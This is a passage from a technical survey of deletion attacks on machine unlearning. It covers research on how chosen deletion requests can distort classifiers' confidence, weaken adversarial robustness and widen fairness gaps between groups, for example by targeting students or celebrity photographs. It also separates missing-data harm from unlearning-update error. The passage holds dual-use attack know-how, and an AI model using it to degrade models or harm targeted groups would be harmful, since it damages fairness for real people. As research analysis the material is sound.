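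Unlike most studies, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary users delete data too. When these users accounted for 60 percent of the deleted points, the trigger still worked about 75 percent of the time. This test used the first-order update and an attacker who owned 40 percent of the data. When such an attacker did not know the model and had to use a substitute, success rates ranged from 22 to 65 percent, depending on which networks were used as the model and the substitute.

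None of these figures shows that the attack would work against retraining. Liu and colleagues tested SISA only with a separate attack that plants doctored pictures before training, so those results are not evidence about attacks that use only deletion requests.

### Distorting the model's confidence

Many people use a model's confidence to decide when to check its answer. Suppose the mushroom app labels a picture "edible" and users ask an expert whenever the app's confidence is below 90 percent. An attack that raises its confidence in a wrong answer from 60 to 95 percent would leave the label unchanged, but users would no longer ask the expert. An attack that lowers its confidence in correct answers would lead users to ask the expert many unnecessary questions.

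*Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* tests both kinds of attack and a combination of the two. All three are deletion attacks because the attacker can keep or delete each available training point but cannot change it. In addition to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 results described earlier, the paper reports results on CIFAR-100, where the combined attack raised the calibration error from 0.204 to 0.431, compared with 0.209 after random deletions. After the combined attack, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 43 percentage points on average.

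Standard ways of improving confidence estimates reduced the damage but did not prevent it. One method, a deep ensemble, averages the predictions of several networks. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the ensemble's calibration error from 0.115 to 0.287. With temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence levels with a single number, the error rose from 0.138 to 0.242.

A smaller training set alone would not explain such large changes. The researchers prove that, for a simple classifier with d input features and n training points, the calibration error is roughly proportional to d/n when this ratio is small. Under that rule, randomly deleting 5 percent of the data would raise the error by about 5 percent, from 0.204 to 0.215 in the CIFAR-100 example, whereas the attack more than doubled it. Deep networks may not follow this rule, but random deletions also had little effect in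 the experiment.

Most of the results come from the first-order update, so the attack might exploit that update rather than the loss of the data. The researchers also gave forget sets chosen against the first-order update to owners who used other methods, including SISA, and the sets still distorted confidence. Because SISA retrains the affected models, this is some evidence that the missing data matter. The study does not give the number of deletions, so the damage per request cannot be calculated.

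### Accuracy on deliberately altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Owners can defend against this with adversarial training, which means training the model on altered inputs until it resists them. *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of how deletions affect this resistance. It comes from the same group as the static and sequential attacks.

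The researchers began with test images that the model classified correctly even after an alteration of up to 3 percent of the brightness range per pixel. For each image, they chose training points to delete and then tried another alteration within the same limit. They removed the training points whole and altered only the test image.

Like Barash and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attack, the method is meant to empty the region around the target image, but it gives priority to deleting neighbours on the side of the wrong label towards which an alteration pushes the image. It measures distance between the network's internal representations of images instead of comparing raw pixels.

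Deleting 100 training points for each target made about 88 percent of these previously resistant images vulnerable on CIFAR-10, and about 90 percent on the photographs of house numbers. On CIFAR-10, 100 points are 0.2 percent of the training set. Random deletions made far fewer images vulnerable, and deleting the target's nearest neighbours by raw pixels worked only slightly better than random deletion. However, the attacker could request the deletion of any training point, and the owner used the first-order update.

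A test with SISA comes closer to retraining. With 50 deletions per target, one standard method of altering images succeeded about 66 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the effect does not depend entirely on a faulty update, but the test did not compare these deletions with random ones under SISA, and retraining alone could make some of the images vulnerable.

Deletions also helped an attacker who did not know the model. On ImageNet, the attacker used a substitute network to choose the forget set and alter the images, then tried both on a different network that had not been adversarially trained. Before any deletions, the altered images fooled that network 61 percent of the time. The rate rose to 88 percent after 10 deletions and 96 percent after 30.

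All these success rates are for individual targets, each with its own forget set. The paper reports average accuracy on altered images only after random deletions. Randomly removing between 2 and 10 percent of the training data noticeably weakened adversarially trained models, but those models had also gone through the first-order update. It is still unknown how a single chosen forget set would affect average accuracy on altered images.

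Zhao and colleagues argue theoretically that losing data makes a model less robust, but their argument explains little about attacks that delete only a few points. In their model, the average number of training points near any location falls in proportion to the size of the training set, so deleting 100 of 50,000 points lowers the average by only 0.2 percent. The attack concentrates those 100 deletions around one image, which leaves the training data near most other images untouched.

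## Experiments on fairness between groups

Deletions can also make a model worse for one group of people than for another. Most of these experiments group people by a protected attribute such as sex or race. Qian and colleagues ran the main experiment in which an attacker chooses the records. Other researchers deleted records from one group at random, and some of their evidence is stronger because it comes from fully retrained models.

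### Measuring the gap

Suppose a university uses a model to predict which students will pass a course. Let S be a student's group, a or b. Let Y be 1 if the student passes and Ŷ be 1 if the model predicts a pass.

Demographic parity requires the model to predict a pass equally often in both groups:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=a)=P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=b).$$

Equalized odds compares only students with the same true outcome. For y = 0 and for y = 1, it requires

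$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=a, Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=b, Y=y).$$

For y = 1, this probability is the true-positive rate, the share of passing students whom the model expects to pass. For y = 0, it is the false-positive rate, the share of failing students whom the model wrongly expects to pass. The absolute equalized odds difference, or equalized odds gap for short, is the average of the two differences between the groups:

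$$\tfrac12\Big(|\mathrm{TPR}_a-\mathrm{TPR}_b|+|\mathrm{FPR}_a-\mathrm{FPR}_b|\Big).$$

It runs from 0, for equal treatment, to 1.

A deletion attack can widen the gap between groups without changing the overall figures much. Suppose group b makes up 10 percent of the students, and both groups start with a true-positive rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 20 percent. An attack lowers group b's true-positive rate to 74 percent. The overall true-positive rate falls by only 0.6 points, to 79.4 percent. If half of all students pass, overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points. The equalized odds gap rises from 0 to 0.03, because it averages the six-point difference in true-positive rates with the zero difference in false-positive rates.

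The owner might not notice the attack even when checking group b separately. A test set of 1,000 students would contain 50 from group b who pass, and the attack would make the model misclassify three more of them. Retraining a neural network on unchanged data could change that many predictions. The overall true-positive rate would stay the same if group a's rate rose by two-thirds of a percentage point at the same time.

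### An attack on predictions about students

In Qian and colleagues' experiments, the attacker maximises a fairness loss minus the ordinary training loss, both measured on the remaining data after the update. The attacker searches using the gradient method for yes-or-no choices described earlier.

Neither version of the fairness loss is the equalized odds gap itself, which is hard to optimise because it depends on counts of predicted labels. Both use F(x), the model's raw score for a student before it becomes a probability. The individual version takes every pair of students with the same outcome, one from each group, and adds up the squared differences in their scores:

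$$\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_{\substack{i\in G_1,\;j\in G_2\\ y_i=y_j}}\|F(x_i)-F(x_j)\|^2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups $G_1$ and $G_2$.

A group version should let differences in opposite directions cancel before squaring. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, use this form:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_{\substack{i\in G_1,\;j\in G_2\\ y_i=y_j}}\big(F(x_i)-F(x_j)\big)\right)^2.$$

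Suppose the average covers only two pairs, and the woman scores 2 higher than the man in one and 2 lower in the other. The individual loss is then 4 and this group loss is 0. Qian and colleagues describe their group version in the same way, but their formula takes the size of each difference before averaging, so the differences don't cancel and the loss is again 4. Their attacker can therefore raise the loss by spreading scores out within the groups, without making either group worse off on average. In practice, the attacks did widen the equalized odds gap. Attacks with the individual loss also widened it, but less efficiently.

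The experiments used three education datasets. The largest contains records of 21,562 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, and the task is to predict whether they pass. Student Performance covers 649 school students, and the task is to predict whether their final grade is high or low. The smallest, xAPI-Edu-Data, covers 480 students from an online learning system. On each dataset, Qian and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model and two small neural networks. Gender was the protected attribute, and the first-order update was the unlearning method. They compared the attack with random deletion from the whole training set, from the smaller group and from the larger group, and repeated each experiment ten times.

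Their main measure is the increase in the equalized odds gap relative to its starting value. For logistic regression on Student Performance, this ratio was about 2.1 for the attack and below 0.1 for all three kinds of random deletion. But the starting gap was only 0.036. If the ratio is the increase divided by the starting gap, as the near-zero values for random deletion suggest, the attack raised the gap to about 0.11. The same absolute increase on the Open University data, where logistic regression started with a gap of 0.108, would give a ratio of only 0.7.

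A gap measured on so few students is also unstable. If a fifth of the 649 students were in the test set, about 130 students would be split four ways by sex and grade. In a cell of 13 students, one changed prediction moves the cell's rate by 7.7 points and the equalized odds gap by 3.8 points, which is more than the starting gap. The exact figure of 2.1 therefore means little, although the low ratios for random deletion make it unlikely that noise explains the result.

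Qian and colleagues conclude that accuracy held up. Their own figures support this for Student Performance but not for the other datasets:

| Dataset | Model | Equalized odds gap before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open University | Logistic regression | 0.108 | 74.9% | 78.0% |
| Open University | Network, one hidden layer | 0.056 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| Open University | Network, two hidden layers | 0.045 | 84.7% | 80.3% |
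| Student Performance | Logistic regression | 0.036 | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| Student Performance | Network, one hidden layer | 0.043 | 92.5% | 91.1% |
| Student Performance | Network, two hidden layers | 0.035 | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| xAPI-Edu-Data | Logistic regression | 0.052 | 82.6% | 76.0% |
| xAPI-Edu-Data | Network, one hidden layer | 0.047 | 84.6% | 80.8% |
| xAPI-Edu-Data | Network, two hidden layers | 0.041 | 82.3% | 81.1% |

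In four of the nine cases, accuracy fell by roughly four to seven points. An owner with thousands of test records would notice a six-point drop on the Open University data. The attack was hardest to notice on Student Performance, where the dataset is small and the gap is hard to measure. Qian and colleagues do not state how many records the attacker deleted, so the damage per request is unknown.

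The attack also worked on the Student Performance dataset with three other unlearning methods, including SISA. Forget sets chosen against one method also widened the gap between groups under other methods. The SISA result suggests that the loss of the records contributes to the effect, not only the unlearning update.

Other results in the same paper come from partial alteration, in which the attacker has the owner change values inside a record instead of removing it. With a budget of 20 percent, these changes gave a ratio of about 2.0 for logistic regression on the Open University data. When Qian and colleagues chose changes using logistic regression as the substitute and applied them to the two neural networks, the ratios were 1.14 and 1.19. The experiments on poverty and disability also used partial alteration. None of these results are evidence about deletion attacks, so it remains open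 whether whole-record forget sets transfer between different types of model.

### Random deletion from one group

An attacker may be able to make a model less fair without optimising which records to delete. Deleting records at random from one group shifts the mix of groups in the training set. Random deletion across the whole set usually has little effect on fairness because it leaves that mix almost unchanged.

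Zhao and colleagues randomly deleted up to half of the white defendants from COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants that researchers use to train models to predict reoffending. White defendants are the smaller of the two racial groups in the data. The gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds both widened. The plotted values lie roughly between 0.25 and 0.35, so the model already treated the groups very differently before any deletion, and the gaps grew by at most about 0.1.

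The result does not show that the deletions harmed white defendants. A positive prediction on COMPAS is a prediction that someone will reoffend, so the gap would also widen if the group with the lower rate of positive predictions received even fewer of them, which would benefit that group. An attacker who wants to harm a particular group has to look at each group's rate separately.

In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) retrained image classifiers without the deleted data and measured both the gap and the accuracy on the group that lost data. They defined each group by a label and a protected attribute. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model predicts whether someone is blond, and the researchers deleted photographs of blond men. On FairFace, the model predicts age, and they deleted photographs of African Americans aged 20 to 29. On the third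 dataset, Waterbirds, the model distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and they deleted images of waterbirds on land.

The table gives averages over three runs, with gaps in percentage points. The values before deletion vary slightly because each row comes from a separate set of runs.

| Dataset | Share of the group deleted | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy on the group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
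| CelebA | 50% | 24.2 → 27.0 | 40.6% → 34.4% | 95.9% → 95.9% |
| CelebA | 90% | 23.5 → 31.5 | 41.1% → 25.4% | 95.9% → 95.9% |
| FairFace | 50% | 5.4 → 9.2 | 71.2% → 58.7% | 57.2% → 56.5% |
| FairFace | 90% | 5.5 → 23.1 | 69.0% → 37.1% | 56.6% → 56.0% |
| Waterbirds | 50% | 26.2 → 30.4 | 56.6% → 49.4% | 87.7% → 86.5% |
| Waterbirds | 90% | 28.3 → 36.4 | 55.9% → 41.7% | 86.5% → 84.3% |

The CelebA result is the clearest example of hidden harm. Blond men make up 0.8 percent of the training photographs, so deleting 90 percent of them removed only about 0.7 percent of the data. Accuracy on blond men fell by almost 16 points, while overall accuracy stayed the same to one decimal place. On Waterbirds, deleting 50 of the 4,795 training pictures lowered accuracy on the targeted group by 14 points.

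These deletions were random within the group, so an attacker who chose the most important photographs could probably do at least as much harm with the same number. But an attacker would have difficulty obtaining the right to delete 90 percent of a group's photographs, and smaller deletions did much less harm. After 10 percent of the group's photographs were deleted, the gap rose by about one point on CelebA and fell slightly on FairFace.

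Much of the damage comes from the combination of label and attribute that is deleted. Deleting blond men but keeping other men makes being male a stronger sign of not being blond. After half of the blond men were deleted, the gap in true-positive rates on CelebA rose from 45.3 to 51.0 points. Since the equalized odds gap averages the true-positive and false-positive gaps, the false-positive gap must have stayed at about 3 points. The model missed more blond men, while errors in which it wrongly labelled people blond hardly changed. In the university example, an attacker who wants the model to underrate women would therefore do better to request the deletion of women who passed than of women in general.

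Redundancy also matters for fairness between groups. Non-blond women are the largest group in CelebA, and accuracy on them fell only mildly even when De Min and colleagues cut their share of the data from 44 to 7 percent.

Spreading deletions over many groups can lower overall accuracy without widening the gap between groups much. When De Min and colleagues deleted half of each of nine FairFace groups, the gap rose from 1.1 to 5.6 points and overall accuracy fell from 57.4 to 55.4 percent. With 25 groups, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 56.9 to 54.8 percent, but the gap rose only from 1.6 to 1.9 points. An attacker who wants to widen a gap without lowering overall accuracy would do better to concentrate deletions on one small group.

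Oesterling and colleagues point out that when a model gets worse for a group, more people in that group may ask for deletion, which makes the model worse again. An attacker could start this cycle with a few requests, and ordinary users might then continue it. None of these experiments tests whether people would behave this way.

### Retraining and unlearning with fairness in mind

A model owner who knows each person's group can give more weight to the remaining records of groups that lost some. De Min and colleagues choose these weights so that each group has the same total influence on training as before the deletions. If 90 percent of a group's records are deleted, each remaining record counts ten times as much as before, relative to records from groups that lost none.

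After 90 percent of the FairFace group was deleted, reweighting reduced the equalized odds gap from 23.1 to 11.9 points and raised accuracy on the group from 37.1 to 53.9 percent. Both were still much worse than before the deletion. On Waterbirds, reweighting raised the group's accuracy by only 1.3 points. Only six of the group's 56 training pictures were left, and repeating them does not teach a network what other waterbirds on land look like.

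An attacker could exploit this weakness in larger groups too. Reweighting restores a group's share of the training data but not its variety. If someone removed every woman who studied part-time and passed, the weights of the remaining women who passed would rise, but none of them would have studied part-time.

De Min and colleagues also tried group distributionally robust optimization, which gives more weight during training to whichever group the model performs worst on. After half of the Waterbirds group was deleted, this method cut the gap to 7.3 points, compared with 26.2 before the deletion, and raised overall accuracy to 91.6 percent. On FairFace it reduced the gap to 2.3 points, but overall accuracy fell from 57.2 to 51.4 percent. De Min and colleagues prefer reweighting, partly because the robust method can raise accuracy on the deleted pictures above its original level, which makes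 it hard to tell whether a model has forgotten them. An owner who mainly wants to keep the gap small might reasonably choose the robust method instead.

Model owners who use SISA can put the records they expect to lose into the same few shards. On census, banking and criminal-justice data, this has tended to produce smaller gaps between groups than random sharding does when half of one group's records are deleted. It requires predicting who will ask for deletion, which is difficult when an attacker chooses the requests.

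Oesterling and colleagues add a multiple of the group loss given above to the training loss as a fairness penalty, then unlearn from the combined loss. The owner therefore minimises nearly the same quantity that Qian and colleagues' attacker maximises. The usual update formulas need a loss with a separate term for each record, but this penalty is computed over pairs of people. In a dataset with 100 people in one group and 900 in the other, a single person from the smaller group may appear in hundreds of pairs. Deleting that person removes all those pairs and changes the factor used for averaging. The method calculates this change, takes a Newton step towards the new minimum, and relies on random noise in the training loss to hide the small remaining error. It ran between 2 and 20 times as fast as retraining.

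Oesterling and colleagues prove that the updated model's equalized odds gap exceeds the gap after fair retraining by at most a term that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. This bound does not limit how much the deletions can widen the gap. If an attacker picks a forget set that leaves a large gap even after fair retraining, the fast update can reproduce that gap without violating the theorem.

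They tested the method with logistic regression on COMPAS, the Adult census records, and a survey of American high-school students, with race as the protected attribute. They deleted up to 20 percent of the training data at random, or deleted points at random from only the larger or the smaller racial group. The method stayed close to fair retraining and generally had a smaller gap than ordinary unlearning. No attacker chose which points to delete. Qian and colleagues cite the method, but the models they attacked had no fairness penalty.

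A fairness penalty should make their attack harder, because the owner reduces the group difference on the same data the attacker uses to measure it. The attacker would need to find deletions after which the groups' scores look equal in the remaining data but differ for new people. This is easiest when few members of a group remain, because a penalty that compares two groups can do little when one has almost disappeared. In the Adult experiment, the smaller group made up 10 percent of the data. When Oesterling and colleagues deleted records from that group equal to 10 percent of the dataset, the results of both fair retraining and fair unlearning became highly variable.

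### When one gap widens and another narrows

A single deletion can move two fairness measures in opposite directions. In the university example, suppose 60 percent of group a and 40 percent of group b pass. The model has a true-positive rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 20 percent in both groups, so the equalized odds gap is zero. It predicts a pass for 56 percent of group a and 44 percent of group b, so the demographic parity gap is 12 percentage points.

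An attacker now removes records of students in group b who failed, and the model predicts a pass more often for that group. Suppose its true-positive rate for group b rises to 90 percent and its false-positive rate to 33.3 percent. The model then predicts a pass for 56 percent of each group, so the demographic parity gap disappears. The equalized odds gap rises from 0 to 11.7 points, and accuracy in group b falls from 80 to 76 percent. An owner who monitors only demographic parity would think the model had become fairer.

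If the attacker instead removes students in group b who passed, both measures can get worse. With a true-positive rate of 70 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the model predicts a pass for only 34 percent of group b. The demographic parity gap rises to 22 points and the equalized odds gap to 10. Whether each gap grows or shrinks depends on the outcomes in the deleted records as well as on their group.

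In real data too, harm can show up in one measure but not in another. When De Min and colleagues deleted half of the blond men from CelebA, the demographic parity gap rose by about 0.1 points and the true-positive gap by 5.7. Blond men are only about 2 percent of the men in the data, so failing to recognise another 6 percent of them changes the share of men the model classifies as blond by little more than 0.1 points. On FairFace, reweighting after deleting half a group reduced the equalized odds gap from 9.2 to 5.6 points, almost its original level. But accuracy on the worst-served group in the whole dataset was 6.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent after ordinary retraining and 9.4 percent before the deletion. With only three runs, this difference could be partly noise.

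Deletion from a minority can even narrow the gap. On Adult, models that Oesterling and colleagues trained without a fairness penalty became fairer by equalized odds as records from the smaller racial group were deleted. They suggest that this can happen when the deleted records are outliers. Cianfarani and Cohen cite work by Surve and Pradhan that looks for the training records that contribute most to a model's unfairness, to help people understand where it comes from. An attacker could run a similar search for the records that keep a gap small.

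A smaller gap may also mean that the model has become worse for nearly everyone. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) made CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, "forget" young women. Their results show how misleading a gap can be, but they are not evidence about deletion attacks, because the researchers deleted no training records and had no retrained model for comparison. CLIP had to label CelebA faces as young women, young men, old women or old men. Haruna and colleagues use "demographic parity gap" to mean the largest difference between these groups in the share of faces labelled correctly.

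The first method removed the description "young woman" from the choices. In the smallest model tested, accuracy on young women fell from 98.8 percent to zero, and the gap widened from 0.73 to 0.97. Accuracy on old women rose by 71 points because the model applied the one remaining description for women to women of any age. Another method removed a direction in the model's internal representation that distinguished young women from the other groups. It narrowed the gap to 0.53 because accuracy fell by 30 to 34 points for young women, young men and old men, but barely changed for old women, whom the model had mostly mislabelled from the start.

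## Experiments that separate lost data from faulty unlearning

In most of the attacks described so far, the owner used an approximate update. The damage could therefore come from the missing data, from errors in the update, or from both. Retraining another model on the remaining data separates the two. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a model's loss on test data, and let θ* be the original model, $\theta_r$ the retrained one and $\theta_u$ the approximately unlearned one. Then

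$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_u)-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)=\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_r)-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\big]+\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_u)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_r)\big].$$

The first bracketed term is the harm from losing the data, which would remain even if the owner unlearned perfectly. The second is the error from the unlearning update, which the owner could avoid by retraining.

Error rates split in the same way. Suppose the mushroom app mislabels 8 percent of test pictures. After someone has 60 pictures deleted, a retrained model mislabels 8.1 percent and an approximately unlearned one 14.1 percent. The total harm is 6.1 percentage points, with 0.1 points of missing-data harm and 6 points of update error. If retraining on the same data can shift the error rate by 0.3 points by chance, the owner would need to average several retrained models before concluding that the missing pictures did any harm.

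Update error can be negative. In the earlier ten-point example, retraining after both large deletions lowered the slope by 0.962, but the inverse-Hessian update lowered it by only 0.037. The update error is 0.037 − 0.962 = −0.925, because the update left most of the deleted points' influence in place. A weak update can make an attack look harmless even though it would succeed if the model were retrained.

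*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that methods which use only the trained model and the forget set cannot always match retraining, because different training sets can produce the same model. For example, fitting a line through the origin to the points (1, 1) and (1, 0) gives a slope of 0.5, and so does fitting one to (1, 1) and (10, 4.95). Retraining without (1, 1) gives a slope of 0 in the first case and 0.495 in the second. An update that uses only the slope of 0.5 and the point (1, 1) gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.247 in one of them.

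### Requests that remove nothing

In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang and colleagues requested the deletion of slightly altered copies of training images. The copies themselves were never in the training set, so no training data was lost. The model's collapse therefore came entirely from the unlearning update, here gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the requested images.

The table gives the average drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a harmless request of the same size. In the black-box columns, the attacker could only query the model's loss on chosen images.

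| Images requested | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 62.4 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| 50 | 80.8 | 14.2 | 86.2 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 10.1 | 88.3 | 23.7 |

The CIFAR-10 model was 87 to 88 percent accurate after harmless requests, but ten altered images out of a training set of 50,000 were enough to ruin it. The paper's abstract reports a much steeper black-box fall on CIFAR-10 than these results. Two versions of gradient ascent that are also designed to protect accuracy on the remaining data were no safer. In the worst of five trials at each size, accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 images still fell by 89 to 94 percentage points.

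Huang and colleagues also tested real, unaltered training images, which makes the test a deletion attack. They drew 3,000 random sets of ten images, applied gradient ascent to each, and looked for the most harmful set. Unlearning that set raised the error on the remaining images to 30.9 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for a normal set. When they repeated the search with exact unlearning, using 500 random sets of each size, the choice of images mattered only slightly more as the sets grew.

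The size of the forget set thus had opposite effects under the two procedures. Gradient ascent was most vulnerable to small sets, probably because it moves the parameters along the average gradient of the requested images. That average can be very unusual for ten images, but the peculiarities of 100 images mostly cancel out. Under retraining, a larger set does more harm because more data is missing. The test does not show that retraining is safe, since picking the worst of 500 random sets is a weaker attack than the searches described earlier.

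Similar damage can occur in language models without an attacker. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that forget sets often don't match what a model has memorised, and that the mismatch destabilises unlearning and lowers overall performance. If the model never learned the material to be deleted, retraining without it would change little, so most of this damage must come from errors in the unlearning update.

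### The same deletions under several methods

Jasiorski and colleagues made the most direct comparison for a small forget set. They deleted 25 training images from each of three datasets, including AFHQ, a collection of animal faces, and then either retrained the model or used one of two approximate methods. Influence unlearning is the inverse-Hessian update described earlier. Fisher unlearning, in the form used for deep networks, adds random noise to the parameters. In three tests, all 25 images came from one class. In the fourth, they deleted the 25 MNIST images that received the worst raw scores from the model. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs for the approximate methods.

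| Images deleted | Original | Retrained | Fisher | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one class | 99.0% | 98.9% | 84.3% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 91.5% | 91.0% | 61.7% | 80.3% |
| AFHQ, one class | 99.3% | 99.4% | 95.9% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, worst scores | 99.0% | 98.7% | 82.4% | 10.9% |

The missing-data harm was at most about half a percentage point, and on AFHQ the retrained model was slightly better than the original. The update error ranged from 4 to 88 points. On MNIST, the choice of images greatly affected accuracy after influence unlearning, which used the same settings in both tests, but it lowered the retrained model's accuracy by only another 0.15 points. A reader who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the model's accuracy depended on 25 images, about 0.06 percent of the training data.

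Much of the update error occurred even when no attacker chose the deletions. When Jasiorski and colleagues deleted a random 5 percent of the data, Fisher unlearning reduced both the MNIST and the CIFAR-10 model to about 10 percent accuracy, no better than guessing. With influence unlearning, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy ranged from 16 to 88 percent, depending on the settings. Retraining without a random 30 percent of the data had a negligible effect.

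Owners can often repair this kind of damage by training the model further on the remaining data, which they still have. In a typical one-class MNIST run, one further pass raised accuracy after Fisher unlearning from 84.4 to 98.7 percent, close to the retrained model's 98.9. But in the worst case, where influence unlearning had collapsed the MNIST model, five passes restored accuracy to at most 92.7 percent, even with replacement images added.

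*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) is a test bench for 23 unlearning methods, including the five that Zhao and colleagues attacked. Its CIFAR-10 model was 93.24 percent accurate before any deletion. The table gives the model's accuracy after four deletions, one of them random. Unrolling estimates the deleted points' effect on training and subtracts it. Amnesiac unlearning stores the parameter updates made during training and reverses those from every batch that contained an image to be deleted.

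| Images deleted | Retrained | First-order | Inverse-Hessian | Unrolling | Amnesiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 92.93% | 92.90% | 93.24% | 93.17% | 69.70% |
| 1,000 with the lowest loss | 92.82% | 91.77% | 93.24% | 92.49% | 68.86% |
| 1,000 with the highest loss | 92.75% | 91.05% | 93.22% | 93.20% | 69.36% |
| All 5,000 in one class | 84.15% | 82.68% | 93.21% | 83.41% | 57.67% |

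Deleting the 1,000 images with the lowest or highest loss and then retraining lowered performance by only 0.1 to 0.2 points more than deleting 1,000 at random, a difference that may be noise. Neither rule was meant to find the images whose deletion does the most harm, so an attack designed for that might do more damage.

Amnesiac unlearning lost 23 to 24 points compared with retraining, whichever 1,000 images were deleted. The choice hardly matters because the method reverses the update from every batch that contained a deleted image, which undoes most of the training. By a rough calculation, about 92 percent of 128-image batches would contain at least one of 1,000 randomly chosen images.

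The inverse-Hessian update had the opposite problem and barely changed the model. Even after a whole class was deleted, the updated model labelled every training image of that class correctly, while the retrained model got all of them wrong. The good accuracy in that column therefore reflects the method's failure to unlearn, and is not evidence of whether the model could do without the data.

Deleting a whole class is the only case in the table where the missing data did substantial harm, and it required removing 10 percent of the training set. Under the first-order update, accuracy fell by 10.56 points, of which 9.09 were missing-data harm and 1.47 were update error.

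### Forget sets that are hard to erase

Removing a forget set from the training data can be harmless even when trying to unlearn it severely damages the model. *Challenging Forgets* searched CIFAR-10 for forget sets on which the model would still have a low loss after unlearning. The researchers call these worst-case sets, meaning the worst for someone who wants to erase data. On average over ten trials, models retrained without these sets did slightly better than models retrained without random sets.

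| Share of data deleted | Accuracy after random deletion | Accuracy after deleting the hardest set to erase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.17% | 93.45% |
| 5% | 94.51% | 94.67% |
| 10% | 94.38% | 94.66% |
| 20% | 94.04% | 94.60% |

The retrained models also labelled every image in the hard sets correctly, although they had never trained on those images. For random sets, they got about 94 percent right. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) explains that this is consistent with perfect unlearning, because retraining removes only what the model learned from the deleted examples, and the model can still recognise them by generalising from similar ones.

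The search therefore picks out redundant images. For a CelebA model that predicted hair colour, many of the selected photographs showed blond women, a group the model learns easily. On CIFAR-100, models trained without the hardest 5 or 10 percent of the data outperformed the model trained on everything. If the owner retrains the model after deletions, an attacker would instead want to delete points that the remaining data cannot replace.

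Two approximate methods nevertheless did badly on these sets. When the researchers deleted 10 percent of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 72.1 percent with boundary shrinking and 75.4 percent with boundary expanding, compared with 94.7 percent for retraining. Both methods train the model to give the requested images different labels. With random sets of the same size, they reached 87.5 and 91.8 percent. The other seven methods, including two that also change labels, stayed within five points of retraining on the hard sets, so relabelling alone does not explain the damage.

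Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler rule, which was to request deletion of the 1,000 images with the lowest loss. Accuracy fell to 86.1 percent with both boundary methods, compared with about 93 percent after random deletion across all classes. Retraining without the 1,000 images gave 92.8 percent. The boundary methods probably lose accuracy because typical images resemble many others, so teaching the model to mislabel them also affects its predictions on the images it should keep.

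*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports that several approximate methods erased the CIFAR-100 class "aquarium fish" but also reduced accuracy on other kinds of fish. Separating the loss caused by missing data from the loss caused by update error requires comparison with a retrained model.

These results suggest that if a model's owner uses a boundary method, an ordinary contributor with enough typical images, which are plentiful, could do considerable damage. The attacker would not need irreplaceable training points, which are scarce and which most contributors don't have.

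### What the SISA results show about retraining

The next table breaks down by unlearning method the success rates that Zhao and colleagues reported for attacks aiming at a particular wrong label.

| Unlearning method | Diabetes, random | Diabetes, chosen | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Inverse-Hessian | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
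| Unrolling | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Amnesiac | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| SISA | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing which images to delete raised the success rate by 54 percentage points under SISA and by 70 to 72 points under the approximate methods. Since SISA has no approximate update to exploit, most of the attack's advantage seems to come from the missing data. This agrees with the full-retraining tests in *Datamodels*, where removing a few hundred well-chosen images was often enough to change a single prediction.

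The Diabetes results are much weaker. The advantage over random deletion was 90 to 96 percentage points under the approximate methods but only 27 under SISA, because random deletion succeeded 47 percent of the time. Retraining the shard models with new random numbers may have changed many labels by chance, and the experiment has no control for this. The paper gives uncertainties of 0.12 and 0.07 for the two SISA rates, so the 27-point advantage is imprecise.

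The difference between the SISA rate and the others doesn't measure update error either, because SISA starts from a different model. In Li and colleagues' tests, dividing CIFAR-10 into five shards lowered accuracy from 93.2 to 83.8 percent before anyone deleted anything. Deletions may cause errors more easily in the weaker shard models, since each deleted point is a larger share of its shard, but each point can change only one vote. A single model retrained on all the remaining data could therefore be more or less vulnerable than SISA.

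Zhao and colleagues' transfer tests do not settle whether the harm comes from lost data or faulty unlearning. Forget sets chosen against one approximate method succeeded against another in 88 to 100 percent of attempts on the Diabetes dataset. But all three methods start from the same trained model and use gradients to estimate the effect of retraining, so they may make similar errors.

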